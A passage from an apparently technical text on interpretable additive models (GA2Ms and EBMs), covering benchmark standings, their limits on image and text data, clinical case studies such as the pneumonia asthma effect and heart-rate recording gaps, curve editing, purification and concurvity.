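A pretrained tabular model is a large neural network that has learned from many other tables, often artificial ones. Given the labelled and unlabelled cases of a new table, it predicts the missing outcomes without further training. In 2025 such models could handle only smaller tables, and TabArena used the default random forest's results for the rest, which lowered their ratings. A year later, pretrained models hold the top ten places, and the best EBM entry is 58th. These networks can combine all the columns of a table, so their predictions do not break down into one curve per input. In 2013 a GA2M was on average almost as accurate as an unrestricted model, but on many tables it is now less accurate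 than other available models.

The benchmark does not show how accurate a readable EBM is, because even the default entries average eight models trained on different portions of the data. In regression, an average of several EBMs is still a GA2M, but it has a surface for every pair that any of them used. In classification, averaging their probabilities, as ensembles commonly do, produces a model whose log-odds are no longer a sum of separate terms. The default EBM was rated 1202 in 2025, level with default LightGBM at 1206 but far below default CatBoost, another boosted-tree program, at 1432. Erickson and colleagues let a few EBM runs exceed the one-hour training limit, which favoured the EBM slightly.

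A single rating also doesn't show how much results differ between data sets. In 2025, some version of the EBM had the lowest error of all 44 entries on two of the 51 data sets. There is less evidence for situations where future cases differ from the training cases, for instance because they come from a later year. Cheng and colleagues list 41 methods for BeyondArena, a newer benchmark that covers such situations, and none of them is an EBM.

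### Why pixels and word positions don't work

TabArena excludes tables made from images, text or sound. At least 16 of the candidate tables came from images of handwritten digits or letters, and Erickson and colleagues consider tabular methods outdated for recognizing these. The additive form has particular difficulty with such data, and more training cases would not fix this.

The brightness of the pixel in row 40, column 60 is a measured variable with a fixed name and scale, but the pixel may lie on a bird's wing in one photograph and on the sky in the next. A GAM has to give the same brightness the same contribution in both. Pairwise surfaces help a little because they can respond to a contrast between two particular pixels, but they still can't distinguish some very simple patterns.

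In one example, each image is a strip of ten pixels whose ends join to form a ring. Images of class A contain the pattern bright, bright, dark, bright, and images of class B contain its mirror image, bright, dark, bright, bright. The other pixels are dark, and the pattern is equally likely to start at any of the ten positions.

Each pixel is bright in three of the ten possible images of class A and three of the ten of class B. In both patterns, the three pairs of bright pixels are one, two and three steps apart, so any two pixels on the ring are bright together equally often in both classes. Every curve and surface, whatever its shape, therefore contributes the same amount on average in both classes, and the average total score is also the same.

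If the two classes are equally common, the best-fitting GA2M gives every image a probability of 50%. Because the logistic loss is convex, letting the scores vary around their shared average would only increase the training loss. A function of three pixels can solve the problem by checking whether a pixel, its right-hand neighbour and the pixel three steps to the right are all bright. The same argument applies in two dimensions to a black-and-white 6 and the 9 made by turning it upside down, if each can appear anywhere on a surface whose opposite edges join.

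Real images are usually less extreme. If every digit is upright and centred, a pixel's position carries information, and an additive model can do much better than chance. The model would still be hard to read. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, has 150,528 numbers, which form about 11.3 billion pairs. A reader couldn't compare even an accurate curve for one pixel's brightness with what they know about birds.

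Text has the same problem if each input is the word at a given position. Putting "unfortunately" in front of "the treatment was not effective" shifts every word by one position, which changes every input but not the finding. The model has to learn what "not" means in fifth place separately from what it means in fourth.

Counting how often each word occurs avoids this, and a curve for the number of times "fever" appears in a doctor's note is easy to read. But counts discard word order. "The drug caused the fever, not the infection" and "the infection caused the fever, not the drug" contain the same words, so any model that uses only the counts gives both sentences the same score.

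An additive model of images or text needs inputs that keep their meaning wherever an object or phrase appears, such as a number that is high whenever a photograph contains a red wing. Calculating that number means combining many pixels at once, which a GA2M cannot do. An encoder can calculate it first and pass it to the GA2M as a learned feature, but the encoder then combines pixels in the ways the additive form was meant to exclude.

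## What can clinicians read and correct in a model of clinical variables?

Doctors know a lot about most variables in a hospital's data, such as age or heart rate. They can compare each curve of a GA2M with that knowledge, look for a cause where the two disagree, and change a curve that would endanger patients. The best-known example is a model in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia.

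### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict pneumonia patients' probability of death, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, and the researchers considered using them in a clinical trial.

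A less accurate program in the same project learned rules that people could read, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but they thought the rule probably described a real pattern in the data. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where effective treatment made them less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana, who had worked on the project, was more cautious in a later talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017). He said that asthmatics probably went to hospital at once and "possibly" to intensive care, and probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner. Neither account mentions a check against treatment records, so the explanation is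 plausible but rests on the doctors' judgement.

The pattern is dangerous if a hospital uses the model to decide whom to admit. The data record how asthmatics fared with prompt treatment, but the hospital needs to know how they would fare without it. If the model rates them as low-risk, the hospital could send them home without the treatment that lowered their risk. The same prediction is useful to an insurer estimating how many patients will survive, because asthmatics will presumably keep receiving that treatment. Caruana concludes that whether a model is correct depends on what people use it for.

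The researchers knew they could repair the networks by retraining them without asthmatics, removing the asthma variable, or relabelling every asthmatic as having died. They rejected the networks anyway because the data might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women with pneumonia, for example, might also receive unusually aggressive treatment. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma effect too, but anyone could see and change the weight on asthma, so the researchers chose that model despite its lower accuracy.

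### What the 2015 model revealed

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their pneumonia GA2M on one of the project's data sets. Asthma again lowered the score, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two effects the rule learner had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these two have the same cause as the asthma effect, since people with these conditions may also get more care and get it earlier. They would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this. Caruana believes the networks of the 1990s had learned such effects too, but nobody could inspect them to check.

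Most of the curves that Caruana and colleagues discuss agree with medical knowledge. For example, very low diastolic blood pressure raises the score by up to one point. One of the ten surfaces combines age and cancer. Risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. Caruana and colleagues attribute this to differences between childhood and adult cancers.

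The age curve has details that are harder to explain. It is flat until 50, crosses zero at about 70, and has small jumps at 67 and 86. The jump at 67 might reflect retirement, which can change people's activity, health insurance and willingness to see a doctor. The one at 86 might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be noise, because the error bars are wide at that age. The curve also falls after 100, probably only because the data include so few patients that old. The model cannot settle these questions, but it gives researchers specific things to check, such as whether the jump at 86 reappears in another sample.

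The asthma effect was easy to notice because treatment had reversed its expected direction. If intensive care had only lowered asthmatics' risk to average, the asthma term would have been close to zero, and a doctor reading through 56 terms might well have missed it. Readers of the curves are therefore more likely to notice a treatment effect when it is strong and when they have firm expectations about the variable.

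### The gap in the heart-rate curve

The heart-rate curve revealed a fault in the records. It shows high risk for very slow heart rates (10 to 30 beats per minute) and very fast ones (125 to 200), and is flat in between. Caruana and colleagues checked the data behind the flat stretch and found no patients with a recorded rate between 40 and 120. For 91% of patients, the recorded heart rate was 0, which meant that nobody had measured it or that someone had assumed it was normal.

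In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) re-examined this curve with a newer EBM and put the gap at 38 to 125. Their model adds 0.22 to the score anywhere in the gap but −0.04 at zero, the value recorded for most patients with normal heart rates. If a hospital began to record normal rates, a patient with a healthy pulse of 80 would get a score 0.26 higher than the same patient recorded as 0. That would multiply the predicted odds of dying by 1.3, raising a predicted risk of 10% to 12.6%. The error does no harm while hospitals keep recording normal rates as 0, so a test on held-out patients from the same records cannot reveal it.

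Chen and colleagues expect most other kinds of model to make the same mistake, because they too would interpolate across the gap from the dangerous rates on either side. Earlier users of the data had not noticed the problem. Chen and colleagues corrected it by lowering the curve between 38 and 125 to about its level at 0. This assumes that the patients recorded as 0 had normal heart rates, which may not be true of those whose heart rates nobody measured.

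This kind of edit cannot repair every error that missing values cause. Many analysts use mean imputation, which replaces a missing value with the average of the recorded ones. In one intensive-care dataset, 60% of patients had no recorded P/F ratio, which measures how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood. Chen and colleagues explain that doctors often skip this measurement when a patient's blood oxygen seems good. Imputation gave all these healthier patients the average of 323.6, and the risk curve dropped sharply at that point. Patients whose measured ratio was about 323 were at elevated risk, but they shared a position on the curve with the healthier group. No single height is right for both groups, so the analyst has to go back to the data and give missing values their own code.

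More elaborate imputation made the problem harder to see. Chen and colleagues tried two methods that estimate a missing value from the patient's other variables, and both assigned many of the unmeasured patients ratios typical of poor lungs. This lowered the predicted risk over a wide range of the curve without leaving one conspicuous dip. For mean imputation, they wrote a program that looks for an unusually sharp spike at a variable's average, which flagged 4 of the 13 continuous variables in the intensive-care data.

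Giving missing values their own code can also help a reader find out why the values are missing. Each curve averages zero, so if values went missing purely by chance, the contribution for "missing" should be near zero. Chen and colleagues built a statistical test on this idea and tried it on data from which they had deleted ages. When the deletions depended on other variables, their test detected this in 88.5% to 91% of the data sets, while Little's older test detected it in all of them. Their test gave fewer false alarms than Little's when 20% or 30% of the ages were missing, but more when 10% were.

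They also trained EBMs to predict which values would be missing. A missing bilirubin result strongly predicted a missing sodium result, but when bilirubin was present, its level made no difference. This is because the comprehensive blood panel, which includes bilirubin, always includes sodium. In such data, a missing value often reflects a doctor's decision about which test to order.

### A model with 4,456 terms

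Caruana and colleagues' second model predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. They trained it on records from 195,901 patients, including test results, summaries of doctors' notes and details of earlier stays. Because the model is too large to read in full, they examined the six largest contributions to individual patients' scores.

The first patient had a predicted probability of readmission of 93.26%. The four largest contributions came from the number of hospital stays: 40 in total, 19 in the past year, 10 in the past six months and 4 in the past three. The next two came from large doses of an antibiotic and a heart drug. For the second patient, at 92.64%, the six largest contributions all came from drugs, most of them for cancer or for the side effects of chemotherapy. Caruana and colleagues infer that this patient was receiving aggressive chemotherapy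 and that the cancer might not be responding. The model contains only associations between doses and readmission, so the reader has to supply the medical explanation.

Six terms explain only part of such a prediction. The first patient's six contributions add up to 1.49, but the score has to rise by about 4.95 to get from the average readmission rate of 8.91% to 93.26%. Roughly 70% of the rise therefore comes from terms that the reader does not see. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that the number of relevant terms per patient is often below 100. That is far fewer than 4,456, but still a lot for a clinician to read before discharging a patient.

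The four counts of hospital stays also overlap, because a stay in the past three months counts toward the past six months, the past year and the total. The way the model divides their combined contribution of 1.11 is therefore partly arbitrary, and a doctor should read the four as one reason, frequent stays.

Some odd effects in this model have a simple explanation. A few recent outpatient visits raise the predicted risk of readmission, but 100 to 200 visits in a year lower it. Many patients who visit that often are on dialysis, come in once or twice a week, and get their regular care as outpatients.

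### Zeroing, redrawing or deleting

When a term looks dangerous, the modeller can set it to zero, redraw its curve, or delete the variable and retrain the model. An invented example shows how the results differ. Of 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 have asthma, and 80 of them wheeze. Of the 900 without asthma, 90 wheeze. Because the asthmatics get better treatment, 4% of them die, compared with 10% of the others. Wheezing itself has no effect on the risk of death. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model adds percentage points instead of log-odds.

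| Patients | Number | Death rate in the data | Asthma term set to zero | Asthma term redrawn | Asthma deleted, model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, wheezing | 80 | 4% | 9.4% | 15% | 7.2% |
| Asthma, no wheezing | 20 | 4% | 9.4% | 15% | 9.9% |
| No asthma, wheezing | 90 | 10% | 9.4% | 10% | 7.2% |
| No asthma, no wheezing | 810 | 10% | 9.4% | 10% | 9.9% |

Setting the asthma term to zero gives everyone the average risk of 9.4%. Asthmatics then look neither safer nor more at risk than other patients. A modeller who does this in a GA2M also has to check any interaction surface that includes asthma, because it may contain part of the same effect.

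In the redrawn version, doctors have set asthma to add 5 points to a patient's risk. Only this correction can reflect their belief that asthma is dangerous without treatment, but the 5 points are their own estimate. Measuring the true figure would require withholding care from asthmatics, which would be unethical. Held-out data cannot confirm the edit either, because the patients in it received the same good treatment. A model that correctly adds risk for asthma will therefore score worse on them. Software such as *GAM Changer* (2021) lets people edit curves on screen, but someone still has to use medical knowledge to choose the new shape.

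Retraining without the asthma variable gives the worst result in this example. Nearly half of the wheezing patients have asthma, so the wheezing term absorbs part of asthma's effect, and wheezing now appears to lower the risk by 2.7 points. The predicted risk for wheezing patients without asthma falls from a correct 10% to 7.2%. Most asthmatics still look safer than average, and the model no longer has an asthma term to show a doctor why. In his slides for *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana therefore advises modellers to keep suspect variables during training and correct them afterwards.

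*Interpretable Predictive Models to Understand Risk Factors for Maternal and Fetal Outcomes* (Bosschieter, Xu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the same procedure for race and ethnicity. A model trained without these two variables can still be biased, because other variables correlate with them. The proposal is therefore to include both in training, inspect what the model has learned, and flatten their terms before anyone uses it. This removes only the part of the effect that training assigned to those terms. Any part assigned to a correlated variable, such as a neighbourhood's poverty level, remains.

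Caruana also warns in his slides about edits that change only a model's appearance. In a GA2M with a surface for age and cancer, a modeller can move part of the age effect from the age curve to the surface. This might make the curve look more reasonable without changing any patient's score. The modeller should therefore check how each edit changes predictions for different kinds of patients.

### Later models of births and heart failure

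Bosschieter and colleagues used records of 158,629 births at 20 hospitals in the north-western United States from 2016 to 2021. They trained separate EBMs for severe illness in the mother, shoulder dystocia (in which the baby's shoulder gets stuck during birth), pre-eclampsia before 37 weeks, and stillbirth before labour. They tested the models on hospitals left out of training, which is a harder test than using held-out patients from the same hospitals. The EBMs were about as accurate as boosted trees.

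In the model for shoulder dystocia, the mother's height was the second most important variable, after the baby's weight. Doctors do not usually count height among the main risk factors. Bosschieter and colleagues speculate that taller women may have wider pelvic openings, but note that height also correlates with social background. Unlike the asthma effect, this one does not contradict a firm medical belief, so doctors have no obvious reason to edit the curve, though it gives them a reason to study pelvic measurements. The model is harder to use in practice because its most important variable is the baby's actual weight, which doctors can only estimate before the birth.

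The stillbirth model may contain a weaker version of the asthma problem. Chronic high blood pressure ranked only 20th of 29 variables, which surprised Bosschieter and colleagues. They suggest this is because doctors monitor these women more closely and deliver their babies earlier. If so, the low ranking reflects successful care, and a hospital that relaxed its monitoring because of the model would be mistaken. With only 610 stillbirths in the data, chance could also have affected the ranking.

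Van Ness, Bosschieter and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction*, trained an EBM on the records of 363,398 patients from one hospital network. They first cut 1,590 variables to 50, partly to avoid having many correlated ones. Some patients left the network before anyone knew whether they would develop heart failure. To use these incomplete histories, the researchers compared each patient who developed heart failure with a sample of patients who had not developed it by that time. The contributions therefore describe the risk of developing heart failure at a given time among people who have not yet had it.

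The curve for body mass index rises, dips slightly after 30, and rises again from 33. Van Ness and colleagues suggest that the dip occurs because doctors advise patients to change their habits once they pass 30, the threshold for obesity. But they also filled in missing values with the average, and the average body mass index of American adults is not far below 30. Like the drop in the P/F curve, the dip could therefore come partly from patients whom nobody had weighed. Counting the patients at exactly the average value would help decide between the two explanations. The curve for creatinine, a measure of kidney function, rises as expected but has jumps at 1.2 and 1.4 that Van Ness and colleagues cannot explain.

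One surface in the model suggests that a wide QRS complex raises the risk more in younger patients than in older ones. A wide QRS complex means that the electrical signal takes longer to activate the heart's main chambers. Van Ness and colleagues know of no earlier report of this interaction. Their proposed explanation is that the signal also slows with normal ageing, so a slow signal is a more specific sign of disease in a young person. Confirming the interaction would require data from other hospitals.

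### What happened when doctors read the curves

In most of these studies, the people who interpreted the curves had also built the model. *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions* (Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues, 2020) instead tested twelve doctors at the University Hospital Münster who had no prior knowledge of the study. Four had a scientific background, four were specialists and four were residents. The model predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of an intensive-care stay, using 34 curves and 34 surfaces. Each doctor watched a ten-minute introductory video and then saw eight of these curves and surfaces.

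The investigators chose four curves and four surfaces. Half of each group agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it. For each one, the doctors read off a score, found an input that would produce a given score, and judged several statements as true or false. One statement, for example, was that a rate of 35 breaths per minute carries a lower risk than 30. The doctors then decided whether they would keep the term in the model and rated how certain they were that they had understood it.

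The doctors judged 83% of the 360 statements correctly, and their median confidence rating was "Certain", the second-highest of seven levels. Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that doctors can interpret these models correctly. But guessing would get half of the answers right, so if the doctors guessed whenever they didn't know, they knew only about two-thirds of the answers. They got about 60 wrong even though they generally felt certain, which matters if a hospital relies on their review to catch dangerous terms.

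The doctors disagreed about which terms contradicted medical knowledge and should be left out. The investigators had expected low agreement because the question leaves much room for interpretation, but every correction depends on this decision. Two hospitals could start from the same model, have competent doctors review it, and end up with different models. The doctors also had trouble with complicated shapes, weak effects, outlying values and bins of very different widths, so whether people can read a GA2M depends partly on the curves it learns.

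The group in Münster had a team review the terms of its next model together. *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) used 15,589 intensive-care stays to predict whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving it. The group began with 1,423 features and limited the model to at most 80 curves and 20 surfaces so that people could inspect all of it.

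Two senior physicians and the model's developer agreed in advance on what would count as a problem. They then discussed the terms one by one and removed those with serious enough problems. After these removals, the final model used 67 features and was about as accurate as boosted trees, though neither predicted readmission well. The team also tested the method on data from a hospital in Boston, but they retrained the model there. The test therefore supports the method in general, but doesn't show whether the curves the physicians approved in Münster would hold elsewhere.

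### What a clinical variable brings with it

The doctors made these corrections using medical knowledge from outside the model, and they relied on each variable's name to know which knowledge applied. They could question the asthma term because they expected asthma to be dangerous. They also knew that another variable was the mother's height, but they had hardly any expectation about its effect, so they had little basis for calling its curve right or wrong.

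The gap in the heart-rate curve was interpretable because the axis had units. A normal adult heart beats about 60 to 100 times a minute, so a data set with nobody between 40 and 120 had to have a recording problem. Without units, the same flat stretch could have been mistaken for a range in which the input makes no difference.

Clinicians have weaker expectations about a statistic calculated from a familiar measurement than about the measurement itself. The models from Münster include features such as a measurement's standard deviation over 48 hours or its trend over the last 12. Clinicians know what a normal breathing rate is, but probably have a much vaguer idea of how much it should vary over two days.

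Finally, people can check a clinical value without using the model. A nurse can take a patient's pulse again, and a researcher can ask the hospital why so many heart rates are 0. Caruana writes in his slides that GA2Ms are "intelligible only if features are intelligible".

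## When do the contributions mislead even though every input is named?

Two GA2Ms can give every patient the same prediction but attribute it to different inputs, even when the inputs are as familiar as height and weight. The contributions are exact in both models, but a doctor who wants to know what endangers patients gets two different answers, and studying the curves more closely won't show which is right.

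### Single-input effects hidden in a surface

Suppose a model adds 1 to the score of patients who have both of two conditions, A and B, and 0 for everyone else. The simplest version has flat curves for A and B and an interaction surface that is 1 where both are present. Another version adds 1 for each condition and has the surface subtract 1 from everyone with at least one of them. A patient with only A then gets 1 − 1 = 0, and a patient with both gets 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the scores are unchanged. But the curves for A and B now make each condition look dangerous by itself, when in the first version neither seemed to matter alone.

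Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose choosing among such versions the one in which every row and column of a surface averages zero, with each cell weighted by the share of patients in it. If a row has a different average, their algorithm subtracts that average from the row and adds it to the curve for the row's input. It then does the same for the columns, and repeats both steps until every average is zero. This procedure, called purification, changes no predictions. It needs few rounds because the amount still to be moved at least halves each time.

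In the example, suppose half of the patients have A and half have B, independently. The surface starts with 0 and 0 in the row for patients without A, and 0 and 1 in the row for patients with A. The second row averages 0.5, and moving that average to the curve for A leaves −0.5 and +0.5 in the row. The columns now average −0.25 and +0.25, which move to the curve for B. Centring the curve for A then moves 0.25 into the intercept.

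In the purified model, the intercept is 0.25. Each condition contributes +0.25 when present and −0.25 when absent. The surface contributes +0.25 for patients with both conditions or neither, and −0.25 for patients with exactly one. Purifying either of the earlier versions gives this model. A model that adds 1 for patients with at least one condition has the same purified curves, but its surface has the opposite signs.

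Ordinary regression with a product term allows the same freedom. The formula x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ equals (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1, so a statistician can write the same predictions with two single-input effects and a product, or with only a product and a constant.

The problem is severe when nothing in a model's training puts single-input effects into the curves. Lengerich and colleagues limited XGBoost to trees with at most two inputs and summed the trees into curves and surfaces. On data about Californian house prices, the surface for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Purification removed this artefact, which came from the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. On data about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, many single-input effects taken directly from XGBoost had the opposite sign to those in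 GAMs, GA2Ms and purified models.

GA2Ms need less correction because they fit the curves before the surfaces, but some single-input effects still end up in the surfaces. In a GA2M that predicted deaths in intensive care, purification barely changed the curve for age, but it changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, much more because that variable appeared in many surfaces. Van Ness and colleagues describe purification as part of fitting an EBM, so users of the software don't normally need to do it themselves. The purified curves can be more jagged than the original ones because they include noise that was in the surfaces.

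Unpurified effects can mislead researchers too. An earlier study tested random forests on artificial genetic data and concluded that they were poor at finding interactions. The formulas used to generate the data seemed to contain different kinds of interactions. Lengerich and colleagues purified these formulas and found that all the interactions between pairs of genetic variants were equally strong. Only the single-variant effects differed, by up to a factor of three. They conclude that the forests were better at finding interactions between variants with strong effects of their own, a more favourable result than the earlier study reported.

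### The split depends on the patients

Purification gives a single answer for a given population, so the same model has a different purified form if A and B tend to occur together. In the right-hand column below, 40% of patients have both conditions, 40% have neither, 10% have only A, and 10% have only B.

| | A and B independent | A and B correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Each condition, present or absent | +0.25 or −0.25 | +0.25 or −0.25 |
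| Surface, both or neither | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Surface, exactly one | −0.25 | −0.40 |

Patients with both conditions still score 1 and everyone else scores 0, but the surface now adds less for patients with both and subtracts more for those with only one. Few patients have exactly one condition, so the values in their cells must be larger in magnitude to bring each row's weighted average to zero.

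The curves happen to stay the same in this example, but they change if one condition becomes more common. Suppose A and B are independent again and 90% of patients have B. The curve for A then rises by 0.9 from patients without A to those with it. If only 10% have B, it rises by 0.1. Both figures make sense, because A raises the score only in patients who also have B. But a doctor comparing the curves from two hospitals might conclude that A was nine times as harmful in one of them, even though the models were identical and only the patients differed.

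Lengerich and colleagues think the true distribution of patients is the right one to use, but it is seldom known. They compared three substitutes: equal weights for all cells, weights based on the training cases, and a mixture of the two. In the COMPAS data, the choice considerably changed the strength of the single-input effects. In the intensive-care data, it changed the shape of the curve for blood urea nitrogen around a value of 50.

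### When two inputs carry the same information

Purification can't determine how to divide an effect between two curves. If x₁ and x₂ are equal for every patient, the models 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ always give the same score. In the first model x₂ has no effect, in the second it is as harmful as x₁, and in the third it looks protective. The scores differ only for a patient whose x₁ and x₂ differ. If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, for example, they are 6, 4 and 12.

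This is an extreme case of concurvity, in which a function of one input can be nearly reproduced by functions of the others. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define perfect concurvity by a set of functions, not all zero, that add up to zero for every case in the data:

c₀ + g₁(x₁) + … + gₙ(xₙ) = 0

A modeller can add any multiple of these functions to the fitted curves without changing a prediction on those data.

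Height, weight and body mass index, which Van Ness and colleagues mention as a typical set of correlated variables in health records, satisfy this definition exactly, because body mass index is calculated from the other two:

ln(BMI) − ln(weight) + 2 ln(height) = 0

Adding 10 ln(BMI) to the body mass index curve, −10 ln(weight) to the weight curve and 20 ln(height) to the height curve leaves every patient's prediction unchanged, but makes body mass index look extremely dangerous and weight look protective. Boosting in small steps is unlikely to produce curves this extreme, but the curves it does produce are only one of many sets that fit equally well.

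Two inputs can have this problem even when they are uncorrelated. Siems and colleagues drew x₁ from a normal distribution centred on zero and set x₂ to the absolute value of x₁. The correlation between them is zero because x₂ is large both when x₁ is very high and when it is very low, so a table of correlations between the raw inputs would not reveal the problem. But a V-shaped function of x₁ reproduces x₂ exactly. When a neural additive model was trained to predict x₂, it split the prediction between the two inputs, and their contributions had a correlation of 0.92.

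Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, use a simulation with seven inputs to show what this means for choosing variables. The two important lines are

x₅ = x₃² + noise

y = 2x₁² + x₅³ + 2 sin(x₆) + noise

A neural additive model given x₁, x₅ and x₆, the three inputs in the formula for y, had a test error of 0.528. A model given x₃ instead of x₅ had an error of 0.539. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs with different random starts. The noise in y alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, so neither model could have done much better.

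However, their curves are quite different. The curve for x₅ approximates a cube, while the curve for x₃ has to approximate a sixth power, which is nearly flat at first and then rises steeply. Someone who didn't know the formula could defend either set of variables, and would have no curve for the variable left out.

Removing correlated variables before training, as Van Ness and colleagues did, gives tidier curves but leaves this choice to the selection program. They tried two such programs, and an EBM with 50 variables had an AUC of 0.834 with either. Their preferred program, ControlBurn, did not keep gender or race among the important variables. They suggest that gender and race may add little once the clinical variables are known. Even if so, gender could still have a large effect on heart failure through, say, a blood value that differs between men and women.

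### A penalty on correlated contributions

Siems and colleagues propose to reduce concurvity during training. For every pair of inputs, they calculate the absolute correlation between the two contributions across the training cases. They average these correlations, multiply the average by a chosen strength, and add the result to the error that training minimises. The method needs curves that can be fitted by gradient descent, so it works with neural additive models but not with EBMs.

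In the simplest test, the outcome equalled x₁ and a second input had no effect of its own. When the two inputs were independent, the penalty made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.9, the model usually relied on x₁, correctly. When the inputs were identical, the model dropped one of them, but which one depended on the random start.

Siems and colleagues then trained 60 models with the penalty and 60 without it on the Californian house prices. In the models without it, the contributions from a district's population and its number of households were large but mostly cancelled each other out, so a reader might have taken both for important influences on price. With the penalty, both contributions were small, and the curve for median income, which has little correlation with the other inputs, hardly changed. The average correlation between contributions fell from about 0.2 to 0.05. The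 penalty also raised the test error by about 10%, from 0.58 to 0.64.

The penalty also made the importance of most inputs more consistent from run to run. But for strongly correlated pairs, such as latitude and longitude, it made the model rely mainly on one input in some runs and on the other in the rest. Each of these models is easier to read than one with cancelling curves, but someone who sees only one of them won't know that an equally good model relies mainly on the other input.

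Zhang and colleagues object that the penalty measures only linear correlation. They tested it on

f(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, x₂) − 0.1x₁ − 0.1x₂

where x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9. As they strengthened the penalty, the two contributions became less correlated but still depended on each other in a nonlinear way, so it remained difficult to say what each input did. They recommend penalties that also detect nonlinear dependence. The experiment by Siems and colleagues with x₁ and its absolute value supports the objection. The penalty lowered the correlation between the contributions from 0.92 to −0.03, but one contribution was still roughly the absolute value of the other.

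The test function is a less convincing example of curves that misrepresent the truth. Zhang and colleagues say that the individual effects of x₁ and x₂ slope downward because of the two terms with −0.1, but this leaves all of min(x₁, x₂) in the surface. The function's slope in x₁ is 0.9 when x₁ is the smaller input and −0.1 when it is the larger, which averages to 0.4. After purification, the individual effects would therefore slope upward overall. The model that Zhang and colleagues trained also had no surfaces, so its curves had to approximate an interaction.

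Another remedy is to restrict the curves so that they cannot reproduce one another. NeuralProphet, a program for forecasting time series, adds a daily pattern to a weekly one. Every daily pattern also repeats every week, so a flexible enough weekly curve can reproduce it. By default, the weekly curve uses waves with up to three cycles per week, while the slowest wave in the daily curve has seven, so neither curve can reproduce the other. When Siems and colleagues allowed 400 waves in each, the forecast improved, but rapid oscillations appeared in both curves and cancelled each other out. Here the penalty removed most of the overlap with little loss of accuracy.

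### Equally accurate methods, different curves

The choice of fitting method also affects the curves. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared nine ways of fitting a GAM without interactions on ten data sets. The four best methods were an EBM, XGBoost limited to one input per tree, splines, and the fused lasso, which penalizes every change in the curve's height between neighbouring input values and so produces flat stretches. Their average AUCs were between 0.864 and 0.866.

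On data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, the spline model showed a strong effect of race on reoffending, while a version of the EBM that chose every tree greedily showed almost none. Their AUCs were 0.743 and 0.745 respectively, too close to favour either model. Chang and colleagues warn that a flat curve for race does not show that a model is unbiased, because the model may pick up the effect through correlated inputs, such as postcode.

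They also found that the greedy version made worse predictions for some minorities. On census data about income, its loss was 5% higher than the standard EBM's overall and 19% higher for the 271 people in the racial category "Other". In the Florida data, the loss rose by 6% for Asian defendants and fell by 2% for Native Americans, but this is weaker evidence because the groups had only 31 and 11 members. The current EBM software is mostly greedy, so the advantage Chang and colleagues found for the older, cycling version may not fully apply to it.

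In intensive-care data, tree-based curves for systolic blood pressure dipped near 175, 200 and 225. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors treating patients more aggressively once their pressure passes one of these thresholds. Splines and the fused lasso smoothed the dips away, so a reader of those curves would have had no reason to suspect a treatment effect.

Another of their experiments casts some doubt on this explanation. They kept the patients' real measurements but replaced the outcomes with artificial ones generated from known curves. When the true curve for blood pressure was smooth, the EBM and XGBoost curves still dropped at 175 and jumped at 225. So at least part of the pattern in the real data may come from how trees fit these measurements. Similar jumps in an EBM curve are more credible if they appear in new patients, or if treatment records show that care changes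 at those values.

Each method was generally best at recovering curves of its own kind. Splines, for example, did well when the true curve was smooth and badly when it had jumps. Since nobody knows the true shape in real data, Chang and colleagues scored each method by its worst result over five kinds of true curve, on a scale from 0 (the least faithful method) to 100 (the most faithful). The fused lasso averaged 54, XGBoost 52, the EBM 38 and splines 35. Splines also had the largest mismatch between accuracy and faithfulness, so a good test result is weaker evidence of faithful curves for a spline model than for an EBM.

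Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based methods, and the EBM comes first when they add up each method's ranks on six criteria. On one criterion, methods rank higher if they spread effects over many inputs. Spreading effects helps to reveal possible bias, but a modeller who wants a short model may see it as a drawback. Without that criterion, XGBoost would come first.

These disagreements can also arise without correlated inputs. In *Additive Models with Trend Filtering*, Sadhanala and Tibshirani (2017) simulated 3,000 cases with three independent inputs, one with a very wiggly effect and another with a smooth one. When all three curves shared one smoothing setting, splines that followed the wiggly effect added false wiggles to the others. Trend filtering, which can bend a curve sharply in one place and keep it smooth elsewhere, came closer to the true effects. They note that a careful statistician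 would give each spline its own setting, which would remove part of the difference.

### A clear name for a mixture of causes

An input can also be precisely defined and still combine things that a reader needs to keep apart. In *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026) trained an EBM to imitate a neural network that adjusts the output of a Belgian offshore wind farm. One input was the accumulated position, the difference so far between the energy the farm has delivered and the energy it had scheduled for the current 15-minute period.

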